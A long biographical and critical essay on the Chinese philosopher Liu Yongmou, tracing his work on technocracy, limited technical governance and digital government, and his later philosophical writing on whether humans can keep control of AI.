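# Liu Yongmou: career, technocracy research and route to AI governance

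## Education, posts and early work

Liu Yongmou (刘永谋), born in 1974, is a Chinese philosopher of science and technology and a professor at the School of Philosophy of Renmin University of China, in Beijing. He is best known for his research on technocracy, the doctrine that society should be run by technical experts or according to scientific methods, and he defends a moderate form of it. More recently he has written about artificial intelligence and whether people can keep control of it.

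Some of this work has drawn an audience outside the university. In September 2021 about 60 people came to a Beijing bookshop to hear Liu and a fellow philosopher, Duan Weiwen, discuss *Technology Is Sick, But I Have No Cure*, a book the two had written with Yang Qingfeng and Yan Hongxiu. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank whose centre at Peking University co-sponsored the event, reported in *Is Technology a "Smart" Drug?* (2021) that as many as 15,000 more watched the livestream.

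### The discipline and its Marxist parent

Chinese universities teach philosophy of science and technology (科学技术哲学) as a single subject, covering most of what an English-speaking university would divide among philosophy of science, philosophy of technology and the social study of science. It grew out of the "dialectics of nature", a field named after an unfinished manuscript by Friedrich Engels. Engels wanted to show that nature develops through contradiction, as Marx had argued societies do, and that the sciences of his day supported this.

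The field's first institutional base was a research group on the dialectics of nature, which the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up under Yu Guangyuan in June 1956. A journal followed in October. Liu Baojie (2026), in *The Historical Development and Practical Rationale of Philosophy of Technology in China*, traces the philosophy of technology to two short articles on method in that journal in early 1957, one by Qian Xuesen, the founder of engineering cybernetics, and one by the philosopher Chen Changshu. Qian thought the central problem of the technical sciences was how to join theory to practice, and he wanted philosophers to make sense of the "unscientific" guesswork engineers use to solve complicated problems. Chen told philosophers to master at least one science or technology before writing about any.

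In 1960, scholars at the Harbin Institute of Technology published a newspaper article analysing a modular machine tool through the "internal contradictions" that drove its development. Mao Zedong took a strong interest. The party journal *Red Flag* reprinted the article, and the next year the scholars wrote a sequel at Mao's written request. They had also presented the work at the first national symposium on the dialectics of nature, in Harbin, where participants agreed to extend the field from the basic sciences to engineering, agriculture and medicine. Chinese philosophy of technology therefore had engineers among its founders and was expected to be useful from the start.

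Philosophy of technology separated from its parent field only in the reform era. In 1983 Chen defined it as the study of the general laws by which people transform nature, and listed eight groups of problems for it, from the economics of technical progress to the social standing of engineers. Chinese scholars date the discipline proper from its first national conference, held in Chengdu in November 1985. A 1988 textbook edited by Huang Shunji had a separate part on technology, and a successor in 1991 divided the whole subject into questions about what science and technology are, how they produce knowledge and what they are worth. Liu Baojie credits the 1991 book with setting the pattern that teachers still follow.

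Renmin University's press published that second textbook, whose three authors include Liu Dachun, a Renmin professor and a leading figure in the field. Renmin was one centre, but the strongest group in the philosophy of technology was in the northeast, around Northeastern University in Shenyang, which set up a doctoral programme in the subject in 1993. Its monograph series included a 2007 study of whether technology is controllable and a 2008 study of the theory that technology is autonomous. Chinese colleagues had been arguing about the same question for years when Liu Yongmou took it up.

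In *Technological Ethics*, an essay that appeared in Arabic translation in 2025, Liu describes a fear of "job loss" among philosophers of technology. Economists, lawyers, sociologists and media scholars now work on the same subject, and their disciplines are bigger, with far more money and influence. Liu considers why philosophers should not leave the ethics of technology to them. His answer, which is close to the advice of 1957, is that philosophers should understand the technology properly, make recommendations that somebody could carry out, and do "fieldwork" with engineers, policymakers and the public. He rejects the wholesale criticism of technology that he associates with Martin Heidegger, partly on principle and partly because competition between countries will keep the technology developing anyway.

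### Career and honours

Liu's doctoral dissertation won a National Outstanding Doctoral Dissertation award, which was open to all disciplines. A special fund for winners supported his *Knowledge Evolution and Engineer Governance* (2012), a paper on the American economist Thorstein Veblen and an early piece of his work on technocracy. The grant's number, 200902, suggests that he won in or around 2009. That year, the judges chose 98 theses nationwide and named another 363 as nominees, according to CAM-Net Digest's *2009年全国优秀博士学位论文名单确定* (2009). Renmin University's research fund also supported the Veblen paper, so Liu had almost certainly joined the university by 2012.

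Liu also received two honours that recognised him more than any particular piece of work. The Ministry of Education selected him for its New Century talents programme, which supported promising younger academics at Chinese universities, and Renmin named him to its first group of Outstanding Humanities Scholars. Neither honour gives an outsider much evidence of the quality of his arguments, but together with the dissertation prize they show that both the ministry and his own university chose to support him.

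By September 2021 he was a full professor who supervised doctoral students. The Berggruen Institute credited him at the time with more than 20 books and more than 140 papers, in Chinese, English, Russian and German. That is a lot for someone born in 1974, even allowing for co-written books. One book is on the internet of things, another is on how China and others used technology to respond to an epidemic, and the most general, *The Rebellion of Technology*, is on technology's break with science. His stated interests then included the governance of new technology, technology and art, and the philosophy of big data and social statistics.

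In 2023 Peking University Press published Liu's *General Theory of Technical Governance*. He uses "technical governance" to mean running public affairs with scientific methods and technical tools, whoever holds office. In August that year, while still a professor at the School of Philosophy, he published a paper on digital government with a younger colleague, Tan Taicheng of Beijing University of Civil Engineering and Architecture. *Reconstructing the Cognition and Reorienting the Action of Digital Governance* (Liu and Tan, 2023) cites four other articles that Liu wrote or co-wrote in 2022 and 2023, on subjects from fake technical governance to young people who lose work to AI. The Chinese state paid for the research through a major project of the National Social Science Fund on the theory of modern technical governance.

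### Foucault, Minerva and the power of knowledge

Two early books are somewhat separate from this work. *Foucault's Journey of Subject Deconstruction* is about the French philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984). Its title names one of Foucault's main concerns, deconstructing the "subject" (the self-aware person who knows and acts), which means showing how it was put together. Modern philosophy had commonly treated the subject as a starting point, but Foucault thought that institutions such as asylums, clinics and prisons, and the sciences that grew up with them, had helped to make people into the kind of selves they now take for granted.

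Foucault bases his account of how this happens on the claim that knowledge and power produce each other. In a school examination, for example, the examiner has the power to make pupils sit the test. The marks of many pupils yield knowledge, such as the average. The school can then treat that average as a norm, rank each child against it and correct those who fall short, which is a finer form of power. This can work even when all the marks are accurate.

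The second book, *Minerva in Action*, is named after the Roman goddess of wisdom. The title suggests an interest in knowledge as something people do and use, which would fit well with the book on Foucault.

The most likely link between Liu's years of work on Foucault and his interest in technocracy is the connection between knowledge and power, although this is an inference from his works and not his own account of his development. *The Benefits of Technocracy in China*, his 2016 essay for the American magazine Issues in Science and Technology, borrows the political scientist Robert Putnam's definition of technocrats as people "who exercise power by virtue of their technical knowledge". Rule by experts makes explicit the connection that Foucault had to uncover in prison timetables and medical records.

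Liu also kept some of Foucault's vocabulary. At the 2021 bookshop event he spoke of a "rebellion of oppressed knowledge", meaning the rise of technology, once despised as mere craft, against the prestige of science. The phrase closely resembles Foucault's "insurrection of subjugated knowledges", from his 1976 lectures. Liu and Tan likewise hold that relations of knowledge and power are always present in digital government. They cite a study of epidemic modelling in Britain, where the models' authority depended on politics as well as mathematics. In their account, the government at first treated the models as speculation, and when one missed the peak of infections, policymakers used the failure to excuse their own inaction. Public anxiety grew, the modellers revised their work, and the government announced a lockdown. The press and the public accepted the model's results as a reason for intervention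 only after that.

Liu and Tan's Chinese example is the health code, the phone-based pass that sorted people into red, yellow and green during the pandemic. Someone whose movements had overlapped with those of an infected person had to stay at home until an office cleared them. Local authorities then tried codes for other purposes, including a "civility code" and a code for teachers' professional ethics. Liu and Tan object to this spread, and their discussion of how an administrative tool turns into a rule of daily life would fit in a book on Foucault.

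Foucault's influence does not explain why Liu ended up defending a moderate form of technocracy. Absorbing Foucault's view of experts would more naturally have made him their critic. In his 2016 essay, Liu concedes that engineers and economists in office can use their expertise to protect their own political interests. But he and Tan deny that digital government must end in totalitarianism, and they propose restraining it, under the name "limited technical governance", rather than giving it up. Another influence, closer to home, may partly explain this position.

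### Between scientism and anti-scientism

Liu Dachun, who co-wrote the 1991 textbook, has developed an approach to the philosophy of science called "reconsideration" (审度, *shendu*, "weighing up"). In *Reconsideration of Science and Technology*, Liu Dachun (2025) places it between two opposing views, scientism, which holds that science is reasonable and needs defending, and anti-scientism, which holds that science and technology have harmed the modern world. Liu Dachun thinks both have limits and wants a critical stance guided by Marx, who examined science historically and as part of human practice.

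Liu Dachun's approach tries to keep several tensions in balance rather than judge for or against science. Science aims to be objective and universal, but its results always come from a particular place and have to work in one. A society also needs both instrumental rationality, which concerns how to reach a goal efficiently, and value rationality, which concerns whether the goal is worth reaching. He would therefore bring ethics, religion and art into dialogue with the sciences so that each can make up for what the others lack.

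The advice to balance instrumental and value rationality is easy to accept but hard to apply. For example, it does not settle whether to permit an efficient new technology that a large minority thinks wrong. Liu Yidong, a sympathetic reader, seems to have noticed this difficulty. His *Bottom-line Thinking and Reconsideration of Science and Technology* (2024) applies reconsideration to the risks of technology, including AI, and praises it for being inclusive and seeking consensus. But he pairs it with "bottom-line thinking", the habit of planning around the worst outcome, because people who lack a consensus can otherwise deliberate without ever deciding.

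Different teams have written several volumes for the project. Liu Dachun, Ai Zhiqiang and Yang Huili wrote *Reconsideration of Science and Technology II*, subtitled "Scientism and Anti-Scientism". Liu Yongmou apparently contributed to another volume, as part of a team that included Liu Dachun, Wang Bolu and Ding Junqiang of Hunan University. Wang and the two Lius are professors at Renmin.

Liu Yongmou and Tan describe limited technical governance as a critical integration of two rival views, that technology is a mere tool and that technology determines how society develops. They insist that it is not merely a compromise. In his 2016 essay, Liu argues that fear of backwardness has encouraged scientism, a faith in science, among the Chinese since the second half of the nineteenth century. He thinks this faith, applied to politics, is one reason they view technocracy more favorably than people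 elsewhere do. He adds that efforts to make government more scientific can go too far, but thinks that in China the lack of such efforts does more harm.

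## His research on technocracy

Liu came to technocracy largely through its history. Between 2012 and 2022 he wrote papers on Thorstein Veblen, on the experts who served China's Nanjing government, on Karl Popper, on the American engineer Howard Scott and on the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath. He published his own defence of technocracy in 2016, and the limits he now puts on it came later.

### Veblen and the technocrats

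Veblen (1857–1929) founded institutional economics, which explains economies by people's habits and institutions as well as by prices. In his 2012 paper, Liu finds three doctrines in Veblen's work: that science and technology determine how society develops, that both evolve, and that experts should govern.

Veblen thought that working with machines teaches people to think in terms of cause and effect, and that institutions lag behind the technology of their time. He saw business ownership as the institution that lagged in his day. Owners often made money by limiting output to keep prices up, and many knew little about the industries they owned. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), he therefore argued that they should give way to engineers, who would run industry for production. He outlined a "soviet of technicians" but assured owners that they had nothing to fear yet.

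Liu calls Veblen a junction in the history of technocracy. Henri de Saint-Simon and others had already wanted to use scientific methods to organise society. After Veblen, technocracy became a movement. In August 1932 Scott and several allies formed a Committee on Technocracy at Columbia University to look for scientific remedies for the Great Depression. Technocracy also spread to China. Luo Longji, who studied at Columbia in the early 1920s, returned home and argued in print for "expert politics", and the Nanjing government deliberately imported technocratic ideas.

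Liu also places Veblen in a neglected American humanist tradition of writing about science and technology. An advocate of technocracy is unusual in that tradition, since humanists are among technocracy's usual critics, and this may be part of what attracted Liu to Veblen.

Liu has since given up Veblen's determinism, the view that technology dictates institutions. Without that view, supporters of government by engineers cannot claim that history is heading towards it, so they have to show that such a government would work better than the alternatives.

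Neurath belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who wanted to base knowledge on observation and logic. He hoped that planning would lead to socialism and to an economy that calculates in goods instead of money. In *On Neurath's Thought of Technocracy* (2022), Liu judges these ideas to be of great value to a new theory of technical governance. Yet in 2016 Liu had blamed radical technocrats for "the tragedies of centralized planning". Perhaps he values the role Neurath gave engineers and social scientists more than the plans.

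### The case for a soft technocracy

In his 2016 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Liu takes his definition of technocrats from a 1977 study by Robert Putnam, who also described a technocratic mentality with five traits:

- confidence that science or technology can solve social problems;
- distrust of politicians and the bodies they work in;
- coolness towards democracy, with its open debate and equal citizens;
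- a habit of judging policies by whether they work, more than by ideology or morality;
- a strong commitment to material productivity, without concern for how society distributes the results.

Economists fitted the last three traits less well than engineers did. They gave more weight to politics, equality and social justice. Richard Olson, who revisited the comparison in 2016, thinks the difference has since partly reversed, because engineering schools now teach more about society while economics has become more quantitative. If Olson is right, the mentality depends a good deal on training, and universities could change it.

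Liu then distinguishes government by technical experts from government by scientific principles, such as those of scientific management. A mayor trained as a lawyer can govern by evidence, and an engineer in office can ignore it or use the prestige of engineering to push through nontechnical policies. Liu adds that every modern society contains "limited or sectoral technocracies". Democracies willingly give authority to physicians, civil engineers and the military, even as they dispute the authority of climate scientists.

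He sets out four objections from Western critics. Marxists say that technocracy helps capitalists control workers, and humanists say that it turns people into machines. Libertarians object that it encroaches on individual freedom. Historicists and relativists object that scientific principles and technological methods do not adapt to human society.

Liu replies to all of them that advanced societies cannot do without some technocratic governance. His simplest example is a city's water supply, which no mayor can make safe without asking engineers to design it. If the wells are contaminated, the mayor can decide that the city needs clean water and find the money, but engineers have to work out how much chlorine will kill the bacteria and how wide the mains must be. A mayor who overrules them on those points will make the public ill. Liu says much the same about disease prevention and pollution,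 and points out that heads of government would not know about the hole in the ozone layer without scientific advisers.

The water supply example is a convincing argument for using technical methods in government but a weak one for putting technicians in charge, so the critics can accept nearly all of it. The engineers in the example work for a mayor who need not be an engineer, and Liu himself allows that "non-technocratic elites" may supervise the experts. If the engineers want to add fluoride to protect children's teeth, they can say what dose works. But they have no special authority on whether a city may medicate residents who object, which a libertarian would ask, or on which districts should get new pipes first, which a Marxist would ask.

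The rest of the essay is about China. Liu blames the disaster of the Great Leap Forward (1958–1961) on contempt for technical expertise, especially in agriculture. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping moved engineers into important posts, and Hu Yaobang, then the party's leader, proposed that all leading officials should be trained specialists.

Besides the old faith in science, Liu gives two reasons why technocracy has a better name in China than elsewhere. It suits the Confucian ideal of "exalting the virtuous and the capable", since in both, knowledge matters more than representing the interests of the governed. It also has much in common with socialism, including economic planning and the expectation that problems of production will bring capitalism down. These reasons explain why technocracy is popular, but they don't show that it deserves to be, and a democrat would say it is wrong to rank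 knowledge above representation.

Liu defends technocracy as a better and fairer use of power than any other hierarchical system, though he does not claim it has inherent virtues. In a country with a long feudal heritage, he would rather have technocrats than authoritarian politicians who lack technical expertise. He also hopes technocracy would raise the standing of intellectuals, whom the state oppressed between 1949 and 1978.

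The word "hierarchical" leaves democracy out of the comparison. Liu discusses democracy only at the end, where he says that a soft technocracy is more progressive for China than Western proposals that emphasise only democratic institutions and ignore Chinese history. That may be true of those proposals, but it leaves open whether China would do better with soft technocracy alone or with soft technocracy and elections.

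Liu's technocracy is soft because it uses a method he takes from Popper, "piecemeal social engineering". Radical technocrats tried to remake the human condition, while a moderate one changes something limited, such as how a city charges for water, then looks at the evidence and corrects the mistakes. Popper recommended this because people are often wrong about society, and small errors are easier to trace and undo.

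But Popper had in mind an open society, where critics can publicise a failed reform and voters can dismiss the people responsible. John Dewey, whom Liu also counts as an ally, tied social experiment to democracy just as closely. Liu borrows the method without saying who would report bad results to superiors who do not want to hear them. This is the essay's biggest gap, and his later remarks about promotion in China make it bigger.

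### Loyalty and promotion

The political theorist Daniel A. Bell, in *The China Model* (2015), gives a favourable account of how China picks its leaders. In his account, they build expertise by running cities, provinces and ministries for years before they reach the top, a process that elections often cut short. Bell also cites surveys showing high public satisfaction with the government.

Liu shares some of this admiration. He writes of a "heroic stage of engineering" in Chinese cities and infrastructure, and describes Xi Jinping taking notes on foreign speakers' talks at an engineering academy's anniversary in 2014. But he calls Bell's interpretation of how politicians rise unrealistic. He argues that private relationships still strongly influence promotion, and that many experts gain power through loyalty to the party's ideology and good relations with its leaders. He also thinks it unclear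 whether engineers at the top use their engineering.

If, as Liu concedes, engineers rose through connections and then perhaps stopped using their training, China's growth since 1978 is weak evidence for technocracy. But he argues that the more personal and irrational politics is, the more a country stands to gain from scientific administration. This is a reasonable argument that scientific administration is needed, but the officials who would have to introduce impersonal standards owe their posts to patrons, and Liu does not explain why they would do it.

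Technical credentials have since regained favor among China's top politicians. MacroPolo's *The Return of The Technocrats in Chinese Politics* (2022) announces the trend in its title, and China-US Focus describes a cohort of "technocrats 2.0" with backgrounds in fields such as aerospace, nuclear technology and robotics. Liu asks whether expertise got these people promoted, which their degrees and job titles can't establish.

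Guanhong Liu's University of Chicago master's thesis comes closer. It compares officials' records on provincial development with their loyalty to Xi, and finds that appointees it calls "weak experts" did better on high-tech patents and the efficient use of government funds, and also praised Xi's ideological campaign more. If this holds up, loyalty and competence are less opposed than Liu Yongmou's essay suggests, and a ruler can select for both. But patents are an unreliable measure, since officials can encourage firms to file more of them. Experts who are good at carrying out the leader's agenda also may not say when it is failing.

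### The Confucian defence

Liu returned to the Western critics as third author of *The Rule of Virtue* (2021), written with Lan Lishan, then also at Renmin, and Zhu Qin of the Colorado School of Mines. The three propose a technocracy in which leaders are selected for moral as well as intellectual excellence and expected to improve society morally through their policies. They say they do not want to replace democracy or export the model.

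They spend longest on the objection that technocracy leaves the public no part in decisions. They answer that, for Confucians, everyone is born with the same potential for goodness but people develop it to different degrees, so unequal power can be legitimate. They also argue that a competent engineer will pay attention to what users need, and that a virtuous leader will practise "self-restriction", the modern Confucian Mou Zongsan's term for not imposing a personal view of the good on the public.

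Other critics say that engineers are blind to the social side of their systems, or that political and financial interests corrupt them in office. Lan and colleagues reply to both criticisms that a Chinese technocrat ideally has a long career, starting on the shop floor and passing many rounds of assessment by superiors and peers, which gives time to learn judgment and show character. Critics also charge that technocrats reduce all values to material ones. Lan and colleagues answer that Confucians put economic and social rights before civil and political ones, and that a morally exemplary leader with less technical skill is better than a skilled one without morals.

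Lan and colleagues draw their best evidence from Zhu's interviews with Chinese engineers. Some companies hold a "mass survey" before a promotion, in which they ask the candidate's superiors, peers and subordinates about the candidate's character. Only then do they consider technical ability. Subordinates who find a manager technically incompetent will question that manager's right to lead. So something like the Confucian model operates in Chinese firms. But Lan and colleagues admit that coworkers may flatter a candidate whom the boss favours, and that political interests may undermine the system at higher levels, especially in the central government. Liu worried about those levels in his 2016 essay.

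Putting virtue first could even make matters worse there, because the party's personnel assessments count political reliability as part of "virtue". A simpler problem with self-restriction is that it leaves the powerful to check themselves. In his next major statement, Liu relied much more on outside constraints.

### Limited technical governance

By then Liu had largely moved from asking who should rule to asking how officials should use technology. *The COVID-19 Epidemic From The Perspective Of Philosophy Of Technology (Part 1)* (2021) reported his work with the American philosopher Carl Mitcham and the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann comparing how different cultures used technology against COVID-19. His book *Epidemic Response and Technological Governance* covers the same subject. In *General Theory of Technical Governance* (2023), which runs to more than 500 pages, he defines the limited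 view. He holds that governments should use technical means first and as much as possible where these raise efficiency, while remembering that science has limits and keeping the whole apparatus under control. They should value technology as a tool for efficiency and not revere it as truth.

Liu and Tan Taicheng applied this view to digital government in their paper of the same year. They first criticize "calculative reason", which treats governing as a matter of measurement. They trace it to Thomas Hobbes's picture of the state as a machine and to the eighteenth-century French engineers who promoted uniform metric measures. Its characteristic mistake is to assume that more data always means more knowledge. Public health platforms, for instance, gathered large amounts of redundant information that staff had to manage, which raised costs and lowered efficiency. An algorithm is also a simplified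 model, and one that is mathematically sound and runs perfectly may still suit a society badly.

Liu and Tan would restrain calculative reason with technical fixes and procedures for consultation. They give a good example of a technical fix, Singapore's contact-tracing app, which used Bluetooth to measure the distance between people and did not collect their locations. They say much less about how the consultation would work.

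Liu and Tan also want a balance between governance and "counter-governance" (反治理), the resistance that governance provokes. During the pandemic, some people used counterfeit health codes that imitated the moving screen of the real app. They accept that this broke the rules and endangered public health, but they also see it as a sign that controls had gone beyond what people would tolerate. They say officials should understand and put up with some resistance as well as contain it.

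Technical governance can also go wrong in ways other than excess. Liu uses the term "pseudo-technical governance" for cases where officials pursue power or profit in the name of science. Other officials let an algorithm make a decision, then blame the software when it turns out badly.

Liu and Tan are less definite about who should set the limits. They want the law to protect privacy, and they want institutions to restrain both officials and digital experts, who have their own interests and may know little outside their field. They also want a line drawn between governance and manipulation through calm "weighing up" in each social setting. The Chinese word is *shendu*, the name of Liu Dachun's approach to science. Their one firmer test is that governance normally deals with people as a population and does not try to fix the behaviour of each individual. Taken strictly, this test would count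 against the health code, which kept particular people at home.

Liu and Tan also do not name any body that could stop an office that went too far. The limits of public tolerance are an unreliable substitute. Liu and Tan themselves cite a 2020 survey in which more than nine in ten respondents wanted such digital tools to play a larger part in areas such as health care, city management and travel, so the tools could spread a long way before anyone resisted.

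Liu returned to the problem with Li Weibo, a colleague at Renmin, in *The Theoretical Construction and Contemporary Significance of Limited Technical Governance* (2024). They base the theory on humility about science, limited tools, piecemeal methods and openness to different values. They also call for a system of "re-governance" (再治理), which in effect means governing technical governance itself. They are right to ask for this, but they present the theory as a way to help modernise the Chinese state, so the restraint on technical governance would presumably also have to come from inside the state.

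Peng Bo (2020), a public administration scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argues that technical governance helps most with small problems that officials can diagnose and treat one at a time, where bureaucracies were already strong. It helps much less with large-scale prevention, where they were weak, because it cannot by itself repair the defects of the bureaucracy that uses it. If Peng is right, technical governance will often disappoint even honest and restrained officials.

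### Technical governance as a successor to law

Other Chinese scholars have moved away from the idea of experts in power. Lan Lishan (2023), in *Historical Evolution of Technocracy*, describes how technocracy developed from a political utopia in which scientists and engineers held all power into a system of governance. Lan's sources include Liu's study of the Nanjing government's experts.

Chen Baosheng of Zhejiang University goes further in *Technological Governance* (2025), distinguishing technical governance from traditional technocracy and calling it a new paradigm for public management that merges administrative techniques with science and technology. In Chen's account, government has moved from rule by power to rule by law and then to rule by technique, while its claim to legitimacy has shifted from divine right to contract and then to knowledge.

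Liu would agree that using technical methods is different from giving experts power. But the idea that knowledge makes power legitimate is the central claim of technocracy, even without the technocrats. Liu recommends technical methods because they are efficient, which gives nobody a right to rule. Chen also treats rule by power and rule by law as earlier forms of technical governance. This makes law one more technique of government, whereas Liu needs law to be separate from the technology so that it can restrain it.

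## How he came to write on AI risk and governance

Liu wrote about other digital technologies before he wrote about AI. By September 2021 he had published *The Internet of Things and the Coming of Ubiquitous Society*, on putting sensors and network connections into ordinary objects such as electricity meters and cars. He had also published *The Rebellion of Technology*, and he used its central idea that month in his talk at the Beijing bookshop.

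### The rebellion of technology

The "rebellion" is technology's challenge to the prestige of science. According to the Berggruen Institute's account of the talk, Liu said that the two did not properly join until the second half of the nineteenth century, when each needed the other to explain more and do more. Technology's status has risen since then, and he thinks it now exceeds that of science.

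The thesis is mainly about how technology is justified. People used to defend a technology by pointing to the theory behind it. They trusted a bridge, for example, because the laws of mechanics were true. Liu thinks technology has left this "shadow of truth" and now only has to work. Deep learning fits this description well, since engineers trust a language model because it performs well on tests and for customers, although nobody can fully explain why it gives the answers it does.

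The thesis is less convincing if it means that technology can do without science altogether. The same language model runs on chips that nobody could make without modern physics. Useful machines have also often come before the theory that explains them, as steam engines came before thermodynamics, so some of this rebellion is a return to normal. But Liu is probably right that results now carry more authority on their own. Anyone who challenges a system on those terms has to dispute its results, which its operators usually measure.

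In 2021 Liu had little remedy to offer. He warned that obsession with technology leaves people exhausted and passive without their noticing, and that technology has begun to shape their bodies and minds. He said people could only leave behind the idea of "technological supremacy", as Lucy, the early human ancestor, left the trees. He admitted that nobody knows how to live with technology properly. The title *Technology Is Sick, But I Have No Cure* makes the same admission. The Berggruen Institute's summary of the event suggests that people may no longer be able to choose to give up technology's conveniences, whereas Liu's later theory depends on their still having a choice.

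### Reasons for turning to AI

Liu's stated reasons for working on AI are partly professional. They start from the fear of "job loss" in *Technological Ethics*, which began as a talk to colleagues. Liu says that the mobile internet, the metaverse and generative AI drew the other disciplines into the subject. In his view, philosophers who want to keep a place in it have to produce research that society recognises, and a few articles will not be enough. He treats generative AI as a recent arrival, so he probably gave the talk after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Arabic translation dates from October 2025.

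Other possible reasons are inferred from his career. The state grant for research on modern technical governance funded his 2023 paper on digital government as well as his articles on artificial general intelligence in 2024 and superintelligence in 2026. Formally, at least, AI was a new case within his existing project. The pandemic had also given him examples of software that determined where people could go. He doesn't say that either of these led him to AI, but the timing is consistent with both.

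In the talk, Liu sorts research on the ethics of algorithms into three models. Normative research sets ethical standards for AI, structural research studies how a system is built and what it does, and critical research reflects philosophically on what exists and usually finds fault with it. He wants Chinese scholars to mix them. Each model can miss something that the others would catch. Suppose a company uses an algorithm to rank job applicants. A normative researcher would say it must not favour men. A structural researcher might discover that recruiters never open the files of people with low scores, so nobody would notice if it did. A critical researcher would ask why the company ranks people this way at all.

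Liu also objects to the idea that ethics means forbidding technology to do certain things. He would rather ask how to make its development more ethical and socially acceptable. He quotes Duan Weiwen, who said that the task is more to bring ethics into technology than to bring technology into ethics. This is good advice for philosophers who want engineers to listen to them. But guiding a technology sometimes means stopping part of it, so a philosopher who advises a company on a product has to be able to say that the company should not sell it.

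### The new veil of ignorance

Liu divides the history of machines into four stages: hand tools, mechanical machines, automatic machines and intelligent machines. Intelligent machines are still at an early stage, but Liu thinks they have begun to break down the barrier between people and machines through physical interfaces and a kind of mental coexistence. He uses the American philosopher Don Ihde's term "alterity relation" for dealing with a technology as if it were another being. Liu thinks intelligent machines are close to being fully "other" because they are becoming more capable in so many areas.

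People have to make decisions about AI now, without knowing what it will be able to do, how people will live with it, how it will change society or even which moral standards will apply to it. Liu calls this situation a "new veil of ignorance" and compares it to a blind person feeling an elephant.

The original veil of ignorance comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to work out what a fair society would be like. Rawls imagined people choosing their society's basic rules with a general knowledge of economics and psychology, but without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, talented or disabled. This ignorance makes them fair, because any of them might turn out to be poor and so each has a selfish reason to protect the poor.

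Liu's veil hides almost the opposite things. The people behind it know who they are but not the general facts. A translator knows that AI could take her work, and the owner of a data centre knows that it could make him rich. Their ignorance of the general facts gives neither of them a reason to be fair, and may even make them less fair, because each can believe whichever forecast suits them.

Unlike Rawls, who derived principles of justice from his veil of ignorance, Liu also derives no rule for making decisions from his own veil. One possible rule is to avoid irreversible choices, but people would still disagree about which choices those are. The comparison with Rawls is therefore loose, though Liu is right that governments can't wait for the facts before deciding anything.

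### The choice theory of technological control

Philosophers of technology have long argued over whether technology is a tool whose development people can direct, a view called instrumentalism, or is autonomous and develops by its own logic. Liu thinks people shift from the first view to the second as technology gets more complicated. Anyone can see that a hammer is a tool, but no single person understands everything that happens in a power grid, so it is easier to imagine that the grid is autonomous.

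Liu objects that the autonomy view easily leads to the belief that people have lost control, a belief he associates with the American political theorist Langdon Winner. This objection does not show that the view is false, but it gives a practical reason to resist it, because people who are sure they can't control something are unlikely to try.

He also considers a compromise from the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, who holds that technical and social factors shape a design together. Liu gives the example of bicycles, which in his childhood were sturdy and had a basket and a rear seat because people used them to carry passengers and goods. Sports bicycles are now sleek and fast, and shared city bicycles are simple because riders only need them to get from home to the metro. The technical parts are much the same in each case, but people want different things from the bicycles.

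Liu doesn't choose between these views. He says they are philosophical ideas, not theories in natural science, so no experiment or observation could prove or disprove them. For example, an instrumentalist can say that people control nuclear weapons, because no state has used one in war since 1945. A believer in autonomy can reply that the nuclear states keep building new ones even though everybody fears them. Both accept these facts, so more facts of the same kind won't settle the argument.

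Liu thinks the dispute is really about whether people can control technology, and that the answer depends on what they choose. He therefore asks instead whether people have the will and courage to control technology, and what they are prepared to sacrifice to do so. He considers the second question more important, and calls his approach the "choice theory of technological control".

This goes a little too far. Researchers can test whether a particular ban worked, how much it cost and who got round it, even if nobody can test whether technology in general is autonomous. With enough cases they could say when control tends to succeed, which is most of what a government needs to know. Liu's own theory has a similar weakness to the ones he sets aside, because whenever people fail to control a technology, he can say that they lacked the will or refused to make the necessary sacrifices. It is hard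 to see what evidence would count against him.

### The smartphone example

Liu illustrates the theory with smartphone addiction. He says smartphones are so enjoyable that some people ask why they need a partner when the phone is more fun. In his view, controlling the addiction means controlling the phone's sensory stimulation.

A man who watches videos on his phone until two every morning, for example, could delete the app or leave the phone in the kitchen, and neither is technically difficult. If he says that the phone has taken over his life, Liu can point out that he could take back control tonight. But he would lose a pleasure, and perhaps some late conversations with friends, which he may not want to give up. The example is a good argument for Liu's second question, because people often say they can't do something when they mean that they would have to give up too much.

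The argument works less well for his first question, because addiction weakens the will and app designers work hard to hold people's attention. The man needs to use the ability that his phone has damaged. Yang Qingfeng, who co-wrote *Technology Is Sick, But I Have No Cure* with Liu, and his colleagues raise a similar problem about chatbots in a Fudan University report, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, 2026). Their main case is a 36-year-old American who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini and killed himself about two months later. His father sued Google. Yang and colleagues argue that long exchanges with a chatbot can change what a person wants and believes, so the risk affects the person who is supposed to make the choices.

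Liu could answer that a society can choose on behalf of people who are struggling to choose for themselves. In 2021, for example, China limited children's online gaming to an hour a day on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. But the government chose to control the technology, while children had to give up the playing time, so Liu's "we" covers people with very different amounts of power.

### Extinction and robot societies

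Liu thinks it is pessimistic and passive to believe, as some people do, that humans and machines will evolve together, that this may end in human extinction, and that humanity might as well accept it. He asks when scientific or technical progress was ever meant to destroy people instead of serving them. He also asks who would look after human civilisation, values and heritage if no humans were left.

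Neither reply is very strong. Extinction could happen without anyone intending it, and people who are relaxed about it often expect machines to look after human heritage. In *Mind Children* (1988), for example, the roboticist Hans Moravec hoped that intelligent machines would inherit human culture and carry it further than humans could.

Liu's better argument is that co-evolution is a view from outside. A biologist can describe two species changing each other until one dies out, but this gives the dying species no reason to accept it. Liu says humans should judge the matter as humans and choose strategies that protect their own welfare. Someone who cares equally about all intelligent beings would ask why human welfare should come first, and Liu doesn't really say. Still, most people would agree with him, and the burden of proof seems to be on those who would accept extinction.

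He is more relaxed about a society with many robots. He concedes that people in such a society might be unable to say what separates a human from a machine, since philosophers have failed to define the human for thousands of years. He would still keep the distinction because it expresses the value that nobody should treat a human being as a machine. Robots may also deserve better than treatment as mere machines, but he thinks debates about robot rights are fundamentally about relations between people, mediated by machines. Whatever happens, he wants humans to stay in control of technology.

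### Whether will is enough

The most serious problem for the choice theory comes from Liu's own remark that competition will keep AI developing. Suppose two countries would both rather slow down together than race each other. Each would like it even better if only the other slowed down, and most fears being the only one to slow down. Then each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with a result they like less than slowing down together.

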